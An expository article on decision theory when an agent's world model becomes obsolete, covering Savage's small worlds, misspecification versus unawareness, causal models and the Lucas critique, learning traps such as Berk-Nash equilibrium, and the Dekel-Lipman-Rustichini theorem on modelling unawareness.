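# Decision-making when an agent's world model becomes obsolete: unawareness and model failure

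## What a world model is and how it can fail

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, company or country, should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The agent uses a world model, also called a decision model, which consists of the options it thinks it has, the ways the world might be, what each option would lead to in each case, what causes what, and how probable each case is. Most of the theory starts from a finished model and works out the best choice within it. But a model can be wrong or incomplete. New technology is a common reason, since a firm making a twenty-year plan can only account for the machines it knows about.

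### Options, states and consequences

The standard vocabulary comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a description of every relevant aspect of the world. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent. An option, which Savage calls an "act", assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With three options and two states (the egg is good or rotten), there are six consequences, which range from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed.

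Two sets of numbers complete the model. Probabilities measure the agent's confidence in the states and add up to one. Utilities measure how much the agent values the consequences. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is the option, the sum runs over all states *s*, and U(a, s) is the utility of what *a* leads to in *s*. The standard advice is to take the option with the highest total. This form assumes that the choice does not affect how probable the states are. If it does, the probability of *s* given *a* replaces P(s).

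The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe two arguments for why an agent should care about this average. The first is that an agent who repeats a choice many times will almost surely gain, on average, about the expected utility per choice. This gives someone who builds a single power plant little reason to care. The second is a family of theorems. If an agent's ranking of options meets certain consistency conditions (for instance, that whoever ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C), then there are probabilities and utilities for which the ranking follows the formula. The theorems require only consistency, and Steele and Stefánsson point out that they place no requirements on the list of states. An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent even if its list omits a state that will ruin it.

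### The power plant

An energy company must choose between building a plant that will run for 20 years and leasing capacity. It thinks demand will be either high or low.

| Option | High demand (0.8) | Low demand (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the plant | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Lease capacity | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The plant's figure is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, and the company builds.

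It has not conceived of a cheap local generator with which customers could make their own power. If such a machine comes onto the market, the plant will be worth −100 and the lease 60. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the differences between values matter, not their signs. The plant is worth 200 less than it would be under high demand, while the lease is worth only 20 less.

The company's arithmetic was correct, but giving the generator a probability of only 6 per cent would have changed the decision. With the odds between high and low demand still at four to one, the lease would have come out just ahead, at 78.8 against 78.6.

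### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage acknowledged how much his theory requires of an agent. He contrasted "Look before you leap", by which he meant deciding once on a plan that covers every contingency, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which leaves some contingencies until they arise. Following the first proverb to its limit would mean choosing now, in every detail, a policy for the rest of one's life. Savage thought this ridiculous because it is far beyond any human being; nobody can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People therefore cut their problems down to small worlds, in which they can look before they leap. He could not formulate rules for how to do this and left it to judgment and experience.

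*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that later Bayesians, who hold that this theory is the rational way to decide everywhere, forgot the restriction. In Binmore's account, the agent begins with gut feelings, works out what she would believe after each piece of information she might receive, and adjusts her opinions until they are all consistent. This requires her to list the possible information beforehand, which she cannot do in a large world. Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Newton for failing to ask whether the ordinary addition of speeds breaks down for things that move almost as fast as light. His reading is a little stronger than the passage it rests on, which calls it ridiculous to plan a whole life at one sitting. The practical result is much the same, since the theory can be applied only after somebody has drawn up the list.

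In Savage's account, a small world merges states rather than dropping them, and this bears directly on the company. If one egg in a dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state in the world of that egg, but it corresponds to 2,048 states in the world of the whole dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. A consequence that looks certain in the small world is therefore really a gamble. Savage's character Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. These look like three sure things, but the convertible's worth to him depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the money's worth depends on inflation and his family's health.

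The lease "worth 80 for certain" is a consequence of this sort. The company's model would be coarse but sound if 80 were an average over everything that could happen to the lease, including the generator. But the company has never thought of the generator, so it cannot have included it in any average, and its model only looks like a legitimate small world.

A model can be wrong even when the merging is done properly. Savage showed that choices in a small world may obey all his axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities, so consistent choices are poor evidence that a model is sound. This happens because the probability an observer infers from the choices depends on both how likely an event is and how much is at stake if it occurs. Suppose an event has a probability of one half, and the difference between two prizes is worth 10 to the agent if the event occurs and 5 if it does not. An observer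 who assumes the difference is the same in both cases will infer a probability of 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds. Savage thought this was unlikely to happen, but he had no workable test for it and counted that as a reason for caution.

### Risk, ambiguity, misspecification and unawareness

Under *risk*, the company knows the probability of each state but not which one will occur. For example, it may have records from hundreds of similar districts, 80 per cent of which had high demand. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases like this, where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances and can pool them, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for cases where people cannot form such a group, usually because the situation is nearly unique, and he thought businesses usually face uncertainty.

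Later economists have mostly taken Knightian uncertainty to mean unknown probabilities, but Knight's own usage is less clear-cut. He also briefly mentions events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment, and Townsend et al. (2024) read his "true uncertainty" as a question about what is possible at all. Because "uncertainty" covers so much, three narrower terms are useful.

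*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of several listed probability models is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of high demand at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.5. Under the second forecast, the plant is worth only 75, less than the lease. Building is better only if the probability of high demand exceeds 0.6, and the company does not know which forecaster is right.

Under *misspecification*, none of the listed models is right. For example, both forecasters may have relied on data from a run of unusually cold winters, while the correct probability is 0.3 and the plant's expected utility is 65. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that every model simplifies and is therefore wrong somewhere. To guard against errors in her models, its decision maker also considers probability distributions for which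 she has no particular theory. These extra distributions assign new probabilities to high and low demand, but they range over the same states and add no third column to the table.

*Unawareness* is the condition of not having conceived of a state, option or consequence. Changing the probabilities of the states already in the model does not correct it. Whatever probabilities the company assigns to high and low demand, the plant's expected utility stays between 50 and 100 and cannot reach −100. A model that omits the generator is also misspecified, meaning that it is wrong, but a model can be misspecified without omitting any state. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, found that many attempts to express Knight's uncertainty mathematically relaxed the requirement for exact probabilities, for example by using a whole set of them, but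 still assumed that the list of states was complete.

People respond differently to some of these conditions. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, had 125 students bet on the colour of a card for a prize of €20. In one deck, either 25 or 75 per cent of the cards were black, with equal chances. In another, the same two proportions were possible, but the students did not know the chances. In a third, one of those proportions was likely, but some other proportion was also possible. (A parallel set of decks used 0 and 100 per cent.) On average, the students would give up 8.4 per cent of their expected winnings to avoid ambiguity and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid misspecification. Follow-up experiments with risk professionals and with an online sample supported the distinction. The results don't show how people ought to choose. The experiment also did not test unawareness,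 because every student knew that the card would be red or black.

### Why unawareness is not a probability of zero

A company that has never conceived of the generator has no view about its presence or absence. Adding a column for the generator with a probability of zero would leave the totals at 90 and 80, but it would misrepresent this ignorance. An agent that gives the generator a probability of zero gives its absence a probability of one, and should be willing to bet on that absence at any odds. For a small fee, it would promise to compensate every other plant owner whom the generator ruins. Assigning zero to both presence and absence would not work either, because the two probabilities must add up to one.

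Economists, including Li (2008) in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, have looked for this difference in behaviour. Schipper (2013) gives an exact criterion. An event is "null" for an agent if the agent's choices don't depend on what would happen in that event. The agent is unaware of an event if and only if both the event and its negation are null for it. For a disbeliever, only the event is null. Applying the criterion takes some care, because an experimenter who describes a bet on the generator in plain words makes the company aware of the generator.

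The two conditions also differ in how an agent can respond to new evidence. Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning, rescales the probabilities an agent already has, and a probability of zero stays zero however it is rescaled. A disbeliever who follows the rule will therefore go on disbelieving even when the generators are being delivered next door. The unaware company has no probability to rescale, so it must first enlarge its list of states, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to do that.

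Some kinds of unawareness are much easier to overcome than others. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By that standard, a manager who once read about local generators and has forgotten them is as unaware as one who lived before anybody had thought of them, though the first might remember them after an afternoon's thought and the second had no way to learn of them.

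### Beliefs that were always false and beliefs that became false

Suppose the company believes that mild winters do not reduce demand, which has never been true. It also believes that households in the district can get electricity only from a supplier, which was true until the generator went on sale. The company could find the first error in its records. But the records for every year up to the change would support the second belief, and a longer record would only make the company more confident in it.

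Knight wrote that we generally infer the future from the present by assuming that connections which have held will continue to hold. He added that the trouble comes from not knowing what will change, rather than from change itself. If all changes followed known laws, people could foresee them and allow for them in their contracts.

Whether a belief was always false or became false depends on how it is worded. Savage's states are timeless, and "households will depend on a supplier for the next 20 years" was false on the day the company adopted it. For the decision to build, this dated belief is the one that matters. The distinction is still useful to an agent that wants to find its errors. A careful check of old data can catch a belief that was always false, but when a belief is true so far, the agent has to watch the conditions that keep it true, especially if the belief is about causes.

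### Unforeseen states and unforeseen options

Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people considered imported coal a viable alternative. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the decision-makers did not consider the climate, because few people then knew how burning coal would affect it. They were also unaware of ways to generate large amounts of energy from wind and sunlight. Hydropower was arguably still the right choice, so a gap in a world model does not necessarily lead to a bad decision.

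The list of states left out the climate, and the list of options left out wind and solar power. An unforeseen state changes the value of the options already listed, while an unforeseen option adds another choice without changing those values. For the energy company, customers having the generator is an unforeseen state, but renting out such generators itself might have been an unforeseen option. If that business would have been worth 120, building the plant was not the best choice, even if the figure of 90 for the plant was exactly right. A missed option is harder to notice afterwards than a missed state, because people can see a failed plant, but a business that nobody thought of starting does not appear in the accounts.

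Savage considered two objections similar to these. The first was that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. He answered by using four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. The second was that the cook may face a new decision once the omelet is spoiled. He answered by treating whole plans as the options, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Both repairs work for any question the cook can put into words, but she must first think of the question.

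Steele and Stefánsson give an example with both kinds of gap, a simplified version of an Australian decision of the 1920s. A conservationist must either release a moth to eat the invasive prickly pear cactus or keep uprooting the plant by hand. She considers two states, that the moth eats the cactus and that it does not. She has missed the state in which the moth turns to native plants and becomes a pest itself, as well as options such as a targeted chemical. The real moth did clear the cactus, but some other species that Australians released to control pests turned out much worse.

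## How causal beliefs become false and how an agent finds out

The energy company's table records what each option leads to, but not why. A causal model represents the reasons as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. A causal belief can guide good decisions for years and then become false, as the belief that households can get electricity only from a supplier did.

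### Equations and interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop the usual form of causal model, and *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) brings it into decision theory. Factors outside the model determine the values of its *exogenous* variables. The value of each *endogenous* variable is calculated from other variables by an equation.

Suppose the energy company sells electricity to households. Let W be 1 in a cold winter and 0 in a mild one, and let G be 1 if households can buy a cheap local generator and 0 if they cannot. Both are exogenous. The endogenous variables are the price P, the demand D and the revenue R:

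P = 20 + 10W

D = 100 + 30W − (1 + 2G)P

R = P × D

In a mild winter without generators, the price is 20, demand is 80 and revenue is 1,600. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. To predict its effect, the agent replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the company sets the price at 30 in the same winter, demand falls to 70 and revenue rises to 2,100.

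In the sales records, however, high prices go with high demand, because the company has always charged 30 in cold winters, when demand was 100. Someone who inferred the effect of a price rise directly from the records would expect it to attract customers.

Whether a variable is exogenous depends on who is deciding. In Halpern and Piermont's example, the interest rate is endogenous for the Federal Reserve, which can change it, and exogenous for a firm considering a loan. They also prove that if a person's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, some combination of a causal model, probabilities and utilities yields exactly those preferences. An observer could therefore, in principle, work out a person's causal beliefs from her choices.

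### Relations with conditions attached

The company's belief that a higher price brings in more revenue holds only under a certain condition. When G is 1 and the winter is mild, a price of 20 yields demand of 40 and revenue of 800, and raising the price to 30 cuts revenue by 500, to 300. The same increase used to raise revenue by 500.

A company that has never thought of the generator will write its demand equation as D = 100 + 30W − P. This gives the same answer as the full equation in every winter before the generator goes on sale. When it does go on sale, G changes from 0 to 1 in the full model and the equations stay the same, but the company's demand equation becomes false. Whether a causal relation has "stopped holding" therefore depends partly on which variables the agent has listed.

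For decades, the more pictures people took, the more film they bought, so a film manufacturer such as Eastman Kodak could do well by making photography popular. This depended on the unstated condition that cameras needed film. Kodak invented the first digital camera in 1975 and went bankrupt in 2012. *Partially Endogenous State Space Expansion Model of Growing Awareness* (Tada, 2026) argues that Kodak saw digital photography as a low-quality niche product and so expected film to keep dominating the market. At first, nothing the firm observed contradicted this expectation.

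Tada uses the case to illustrate a formal model and does not draw on company records. The dates would also fit managers who saw the end of film coming but could not find another business as profitable. On either account, the belief that encouraging people to take more pictures would sell more film was true while they used film cameras and became false when they bought digital ones.

### When the condition is what other people expect

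By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to advise governments. They used past data to estimate equations for how output, prices and spending had moved together, then predicted the effects of a proposed policy from those equations. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations describe people who had adapted to the old policy. Under a new policy, those people will decide differently, so the equations will change. This objection is now known as the Lucas critique.

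One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for employment and output to be high when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, a supplier who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are going up. She produces more if the price is higher than she expected. Across the whole economy, this gives

output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

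Suppose k is one half and inflation has averaged 2 per cent, so people expect 2 per cent. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output will be 1 per cent above trend. Data from many such years will show a stable relation between inflation and output, and a government might conclude that permanent inflation of 4 per cent would keep output 1 per cent above trend. But once people expect 4 per cent, the difference in the brackets is zero and output returns to trend. The value of k may also change. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, suppliers will attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond to it less.

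The errors can be large. A tax credit for investment gives firms a much stronger reason to buy machines now if they expect it to disappear soon. Lucas calculated that a credit that was on for an average of one year and off for five would have about 4.5 times the effect of one firms expected to be permanent. He thought treating delays better would lower the figure.

Lucas's conclusion depends on the assumption that people choose the best rule for their circumstances and revise it when those circumstances change. If they act from habit or do not notice the new policy, the old equations will stay accurate for a while. Lucas thought that economists could predict people's responses only when people understood the new policy. Some Keynesian economists tried to measure these responses and generally concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. Even if they were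 right, Lucas's reasoning could still be correct, because their objection concerns only the size of the effect in one decade.

Lucas treats new technology separately in a footnote to his paper. He says that it shifts what firms can produce and that a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps, probably describes these shifts well. But technology can also affect behavior through expectations. Households that expect to be able to buy a cheap generator next year may refuse to sign a long contract now, and the company's old equations would then fail before anyone has bought a generator.

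Lucas also warned against taking good forecasts as evidence for a causal model. Forecasters at the time regularly adjusted their equations to offset their recent errors. This kept next quarter's forecast close to the truth, whether or not the equations could predict a new policy's effects.

### Forecasts after the distribution shifts

Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (2014), study how a change affects forecasts, whatever its cause. The textbook recommendation is to forecast a quantity by its conditional expectation, its average value given everything the forecaster knows. This forecast minimizes the average squared error, and its errors average to zero.

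To prove that forecast errors average to zero, one writes the outcome as its conditional expectation plus an error and takes the conditional expectation of both sides, which leaves zero for the error. Hendry and Mizon point out that this implicitly assumes the probability distribution does not change between the forecast and the outcome. The forecaster calculates with today's distribution, but tomorrow's outcome comes from tomorrow's. If average demand falls from 80 to 40 overnight, the forecast of 80 will be 40 too high on average, however carefully the forecaster used today's information.

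The law of iterated expectations may also fail when the distribution shifts between one forecast and the next. Under this law, a forecaster's expectation today of her own forecast tomorrow must equal today's forecast, because if she expected to revise it upwards, she should do so now. Anyone who plans 20 years ahead by working out what she will believe at each stage relies on this law.

The textbook results assume that the distribution stays constant. Hendry and Mizon criticize them on the assumption that it shifts without warning, and name scientific and technological advances, legislation, financial innovation and changes of political regime among the causes. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, goes further, concluding that such shifts refute the relevance of the standard theorems to the real world. That seems too strong,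 since the theorems are still good guides between shifts, although a forecaster cannot be sure in advance that the distribution will not shift.

A shift is easier to distinguish from a freak result afterwards, as more results come in. The result after a freak one will probably be ordinary, whereas results after a shift cluster around the new mean and remain extreme relative to the old one. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a result ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, and the chance of two in a row, if they are independent, is at most 1 in 10,000. The company should therefore worry more about three moderately bad winters in a row than about one terrible winter.

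Hendry and Mizon tested a partial remedy on Japanese exports. They took a model that forecasts exports from their past values and fitted it to data from January 2000 to June 2008, just before exports collapsed. They reported a fall of more than 70 per cent in a year, but they measured changes in logarithms, so the actual fall was closer to half. The model's forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they recovered. A cruder rule, which added 95 per cent of the latest change to the latest figure, had a typical error about a fifth smaller over the next three years, although it overshot at the turning points. The rule does not predict shifts, but its forecasts recover sooner after them because it gives little weight to the distant past.

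### Beliefs about causal models

An agent who intervenes in the world receives data that depend on the intervention, unlike a forecaster of Japanese exports, who receives new data whatever she does. This dependence is central to a theory of causal beliefs that Joseph Halpern, Evan Piermont and Marie-Louise Vierø published in 2026.

The agent is unsure which causal model is right and gives each one a probability. She chooses an intervention, observes some of the variables and updates her beliefs. She values an intervention by its immediate utility plus the discounted value of facing the same problem tomorrow with whatever she has learned.

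Because Bayes' rule cannot revise a probability of zero, the theory also gives her a *conditional probability system*, which specifies what she would believe after each piece of evidence, including evidence she considers impossible. The system must agree with Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

An agent's beliefs and action form a *steady state* when the action is the best one given her beliefs and nothing she could observe after taking it, in the world as it really is, would change those beliefs. She will therefore keep taking the same action.

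In the first example, a governor wants fewer snakes and is considering a bounty for dead ones. In his model, the bounty makes people hunt snakes, which reduces the population from 1 to 0. In the true model, the bounty also makes people breed snakes, and the population rises to 2. He loses 2 for each unit of snakes, and paying the hunters costs him 1.

| Action | Snakes he predicts | Expected utility | Actual snakes | Realised utility |
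|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |
| Offer no bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The governor is certain of his model, so he sees nothing to learn from either action and chooses the bounty, which has the higher expected utility. He expects a utility of −1 and gets −5. His model cannot explain the extra snakes, so he falls back on the true model and withdraws the bounty. Without a bounty the population stays at 1, as he predicts, so he is now in a steady state.

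He found his error because his false model led him to offer the bounty, the only action that could reveal it. If paying the hunters had cost 3 instead of 1, he would have expected −3 from the bounty, decided against it and kept his false model for good.

The second example is a people called the Aitions, who believe that the sun rises only because they make an offering every morning. They calculate that making the offering is worth 9 and omitting it is worth 0. They make the offering and the sun rises, as both their model and the true model predict. A single morning without the offering would refute their belief, but they are certain it would bring darkness, so they never try it, and this too is a steady state.

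In both examples, anyone who abandons the false model adopts the true one by stipulation, which makes the agent's problem easier. A real governor might instead have blamed the weather and doubled the bounty. The governor in the example has either never thought of snake breeding or assumed that it did not matter. His fallback belief is what he would come to think if he abandoned the false model, and he need not have it in mind beforehand.

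When chance plays no part and the agent's system allows for the true model, the agent always reaches a steady state, because there are finitely many models and every change of mind rules out at least one. When chance plays a part, she may never settle. In the third example, an agent chooses between right and left, and each pays 1 or 0 depending on a hidden number from 0 to 99, each equally likely. In one of her two models, right pays if the number is at least 25 and left pays if it is at least 50, so right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent. The other model swaps the two sides. In fact, both pay only if the number is at least 50.

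Suppose the agent gives odds of three to one that right is better. Each success with right multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. She succeeds half the time, and a success and a failure together multiply the odds by 0.75. After four of each, the odds are just below even, and left looks better. After she switches to left, the same thing happens in the other direction, so she keeps switching forever.

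She cannot tell from any single result that anything is wrong, because success and failure are possible in both models. But she always expects the better-looking side to succeed at least 62.5 per cent of the time, and it succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. If she compared her forecasts with her results over a few hundred rounds, she would see the discrepancy. She cannot discover it by updating her beliefs, because updating only compares the two models with each other.

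In all three examples the true model is fixed, and so are the chances of the outside circumstances. The theory as it stands is therefore about beliefs that were always false. To cover technological change, it needs an extension in which the true model, or an exogenous variable such as G, can change after the agent has settled down. If her usual action leads to the same observation after the change as before, she will notice nothing. A caretaker who winds the church clock every morning will not discover that an electric motor now drives it. If the observation is different, she has a chance to notice, like the company that charges 20 in a mild winter, expects to sell 80 and sells 40. Feedback exposes an obsolete model only if the act that the agent chooses produces evidence against it. (The same authors also give a formula for an agent who expects surprises that she cannot describe.)

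### Settling on a wrong model

An agent can also settle on a wrong model that her evidence never rules out. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies agents who consider only wrong models but never see anything that every one of those models rules out. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent does what is best given her beliefs, and she believes only in the models, among those she considers, that best fit the results of her actions.

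The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each result's true probability to the probability the model assigns it, and averages these logarithms using the true probabilities. The average also weights each action by how often the agent takes it. An action she never takes has no weight, so a model can be completely wrong about it and still be a best fit. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. Their agents assume that the environment does not change.

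In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. She would sell an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. Her revenue would be 68 or 20, so she should always charge 2. She believes that sales equal *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values are *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which are outside those ranges. If she always charged 2, her best-fitting model would predict sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so she would want to try charging 10. If she always charged 10, she would want to go back to 2.

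In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 out of 36 cases and 10 in the other. She believes that *a* is 40 and *b* is 10/3, so she expects revenue of about 66.7 at either price. Each time she charges 10, she earns 48 less than she would have by charging 2. She expects to sell 6.7 units at that price and keeps selling about 2, but no model on her list fits her overall sales better. Trying other actions is therefore not enough to correct false beliefs if the list of models is too narrow.

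An agent may also fail to learn the truth when it is among the possibilities she considers. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) consider an agent who correctly believes that an outcome equals α + βx plus noise, where x is her action, and who has to learn α and β. For example, suppose an advertiser's sales average 10 + 4x, where x is her level of advertising, and that level costs her x²/2. Her best choice is x = 4, which earns a profit of 18. If she has come to believe that sales average 14 + 2x, she will choose x = 2 and expect sales of 18. Actual sales at that level also average 18, so her forecasts are right on average, and she earns 16 without ever suspecting that she could earn 18.

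To learn what advertising does, the advertiser has to vary how much she spends. The precision she gains about β in each period grows with the square of the gap between that period's spending and her past average. As her beliefs settle, her spending settles too, and she soon learns almost nothing more about β. Kaji and colleagues prove that for a wide class of decision rules, including the advertiser's, the agent ends up with a wrong value of β with probability one, for almost every true pair of values. The rule must respond smoothly to beliefs, and it must respond to some revisions that leave the forecast unchanged. The result doesn't cover a rule that aims at a fixed level of sales, or an agent who deliberately spends more or less to learn. They treat the case of deliberate learning in a companion paper. They suggest that their result matters for automated systems, including AI agents, which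 often maximise only the current period's payoff.

Kaji and colleagues keep α and β fixed, but their updating formula suggests what would happen if a new technology changed them. Under the formula, an agent whose action equals her past average attributes the whole forecasting error to α. Suppose a new medium makes advertising more effective and raises β from 4 to 6, so that sales at a spending level of 2 rise from 18 to 22. After enough periods, the advertiser will wrongly conclude that her basic sales have risen from 14 to 18. She will go on spending 2, although the best level is now 6.

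### From failed predictions to a new framework

These agents choose among models that somebody has already written down. Tada's theory, which includes the Kodak example, is about how people come to describe the world differently. It starts from the technology, institutions and values of a period, which he calls a socio-technological framework. This framework determines which states people can distinguish and which actions they can take. Before microscopes, for example, nobody could tell whether a well contained cholera bacteria.

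People use a framework to predict the outcome of each action, and they keep it if the prediction comes true. If the prediction fails, they move to a more advanced framework that would have predicted the outcome correctly. Tada calls the mismatch between prediction and outcome "cognitive dissonance". For example, many people in the nineteenth century believed that cholera spread through the air. If so, workers in badly infected areas should have caught it too, but the physician John Snow's observations contradicted this.

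Tada proves that the revisions must eventually stop if there are finitely many possible states and actions. Each failure involves a particular combination of state and action. Once a new framework accounts for that combination, the same combination can't produce another failure, so the possible failures run out. The proof assumes that every more advanced framework also gets the combination right. This is a strong assumption, because a new framework that explains one failure may fail to predict something that the old one predicted well.

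An agent may stop revising its framework while the framework is still wrong. People may keep making wrong predictions about combinations they never encounter, just as the Aitions do. Tada's example is a firm that believes its old technology is more profitable than a cleaner one. As long as nothing it observes contradicts this belief, the firm has no reason to develop the alternative, and a subsidy or a consumer boycott may be needed to change its mind. But the state of the world can vary in this theory, so a framework that has worked for decades may fail when a new state occurs.

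Tada takes the set of frameworks as given, and therefore does not explain where a new framework comes from. He also leaves out probabilities, so his theory does not determine how confident people should be in their old beliefs after they adopt a new framework.

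## Unawareness and how beliefs should change when new possibilities appear

When the energy company first thinks of the local generator, its probabilities for high and low demand already add up to one, so it has to take some probability away from them to make room for the new state. A theory of this change must specify how much to take from each. It also needs a precise description of an agent that has not conceived of something, which is surprisingly hard to write down.

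### Not knowing that one does not know

Economists usually model knowledge with a single set of states. An event is a subset of these states, such as all those in which demand is high. In each state, the agent considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows the event E. The states outside K(E) also form an event, "she does not know E", which she may or may not know.

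In 1994, Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini used this to define unawareness. An agent is unaware of an event if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))

A company that wonders whether a cheap generator will go on sale knows that it doesn't know the answer, while a company that has never thought of such a machine is unaware that there is anything it doesn't know.

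Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, applied the definition to a variation of a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. One night there is no sound, and Holmes infers that there was no intruder. Watson understands a bark or a howl but infers nothing from silence, so he still considers all three states possible, with a man, a strange dog or no intruder.

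On that night, Watson does not know that a man broke in. To know that he does not know this, he would have to rule out the state in which a man broke in, because in that state the dog would have barked and he would know. He cannot rule it out, so under the definition he is unaware of the break-in. This seems right, since Watson has overlooked that the dog would have barked at an intruder.

The next step goes wrong because it makes Watson aware of the event that he is unaware of a break-in. A person may well suspect that he is missing something, but he cannot have in mind exactly what he is missing. The result follows because "Watson is unaware of a break-in" holds only on a quiet night, one without intruders, and Watson never knows for certain that the night is quiet. "Watson does not know that he is unaware of a break-in" therefore holds in every state, and he knows whatever holds in every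 state. So he knows that he does not know he is unaware of a break-in, which by the definition makes him aware of that event.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Dekel and colleagues proved that the trouble goes far beyond Watson. They began with three conditions that any kind of unawareness should meet:

- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know E.
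- KU introspection: an agent never knows that she is unaware of E.
- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Plausibility requires at least what the 1994 definition requires. On the quiet night, Watson also meets that definition for the event "there was an intruder of some kind", because he does not know it and does not know that he does not know it. Yet he knows the second of these facts. Dekel and colleagues considered this an odd sort of knowledge, but still too much for someone who has never conceived of the event.

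They then added a standard assumption called necessitation, under which the agent always knows Ω, the set of all states. This amounts to knowing tautologies such as "demand is high or it is not". With this assumption, the agent is never unaware of anything.

The proof is short. Suppose the company is unaware of the generator. By AU introspection, it is unaware of being unaware of it. By plausibility, it therefore does not know that it does not know that it is unaware. But by KU introspection the company never knows that it is unaware, so "the company does not know that it is unaware" holds in every state. The company thus fails to know something that holds in every state, which contradicts necessitation. In symbols,

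U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω)

where ⊆ means that every state in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Necessitation makes the last set empty, so U(E) is empty too.

Giving up necessitation does not help much. Economists also usually assume that an agent who knows an event knows everything that follows from it. Ω follows from every event, so an agent who does not know Ω knows nothing. If we also drop this assumption, an agent can be unaware of some events and still know others, as Dekel and colleagues showed with an example. But the agent in their example is aware of Ω and does not always know it. This violates what they considered a minimal requirement, that someone who is aware of a statement knows the obvious tautologies about it, such as "if demand is high, then demand is high". Every tautology is the same event, Ω, in a standard model. With this requirement, an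 agent who is unaware of one thing is therefore unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They called a model "standard" if it makes two assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. They were more willing to give up the first assumption, because the states in these models are both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. A company that has never thought of generators should not be considering states that specify whether generators are on sale.

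Later writers have disputed how much the theorem proves. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that it imposes the three conditions on every state, even those included only to represent what the agent cannot rule out. If an agent does not know something, the model must include a state in which that thing is false. An unaware agent does not know that she does not know that she is unaware, so the model needs a state in which she knows that she is unaware, and KU introspection must fail there. Fritz and Lederman require the conditions only in states that stand for situations the model is meant to describe. They give a three-state model in which, in one such state, all three conditions hold and the agent is unaware of something. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard state space by revising necessitation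 instead.

Fritz and Lederman also found a different impossibility result, which does not need conditions on every state. It assumes that an agent who is aware of "not E" is aware of E, and that an agent who is aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F. These assumptions imply that an agent who is aware of one event is aware of every event. Any event E is the same event as "E and Ω", where Ω is the event that contains every state, so an agent who is aware of E is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the impossible event, so she is aware of the impossible event too. The impossible event is the same as "the impossible event and F" for any F, so she is aware of every F. Fritz and Lederman would give up the assumption about "E and F" for some kinds of awareness. A child can conceive of a square without having the concept of a rhombus, even though "it is a square" and "it is a square and a rhombus"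 are the same event, because every square is a rhombus.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "aware". Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. In Conan Doyle's original story, Inspector Gregory doesn't attend to the dog's silence until Holmes mentions it, but he has all the concepts he needs to think of it.

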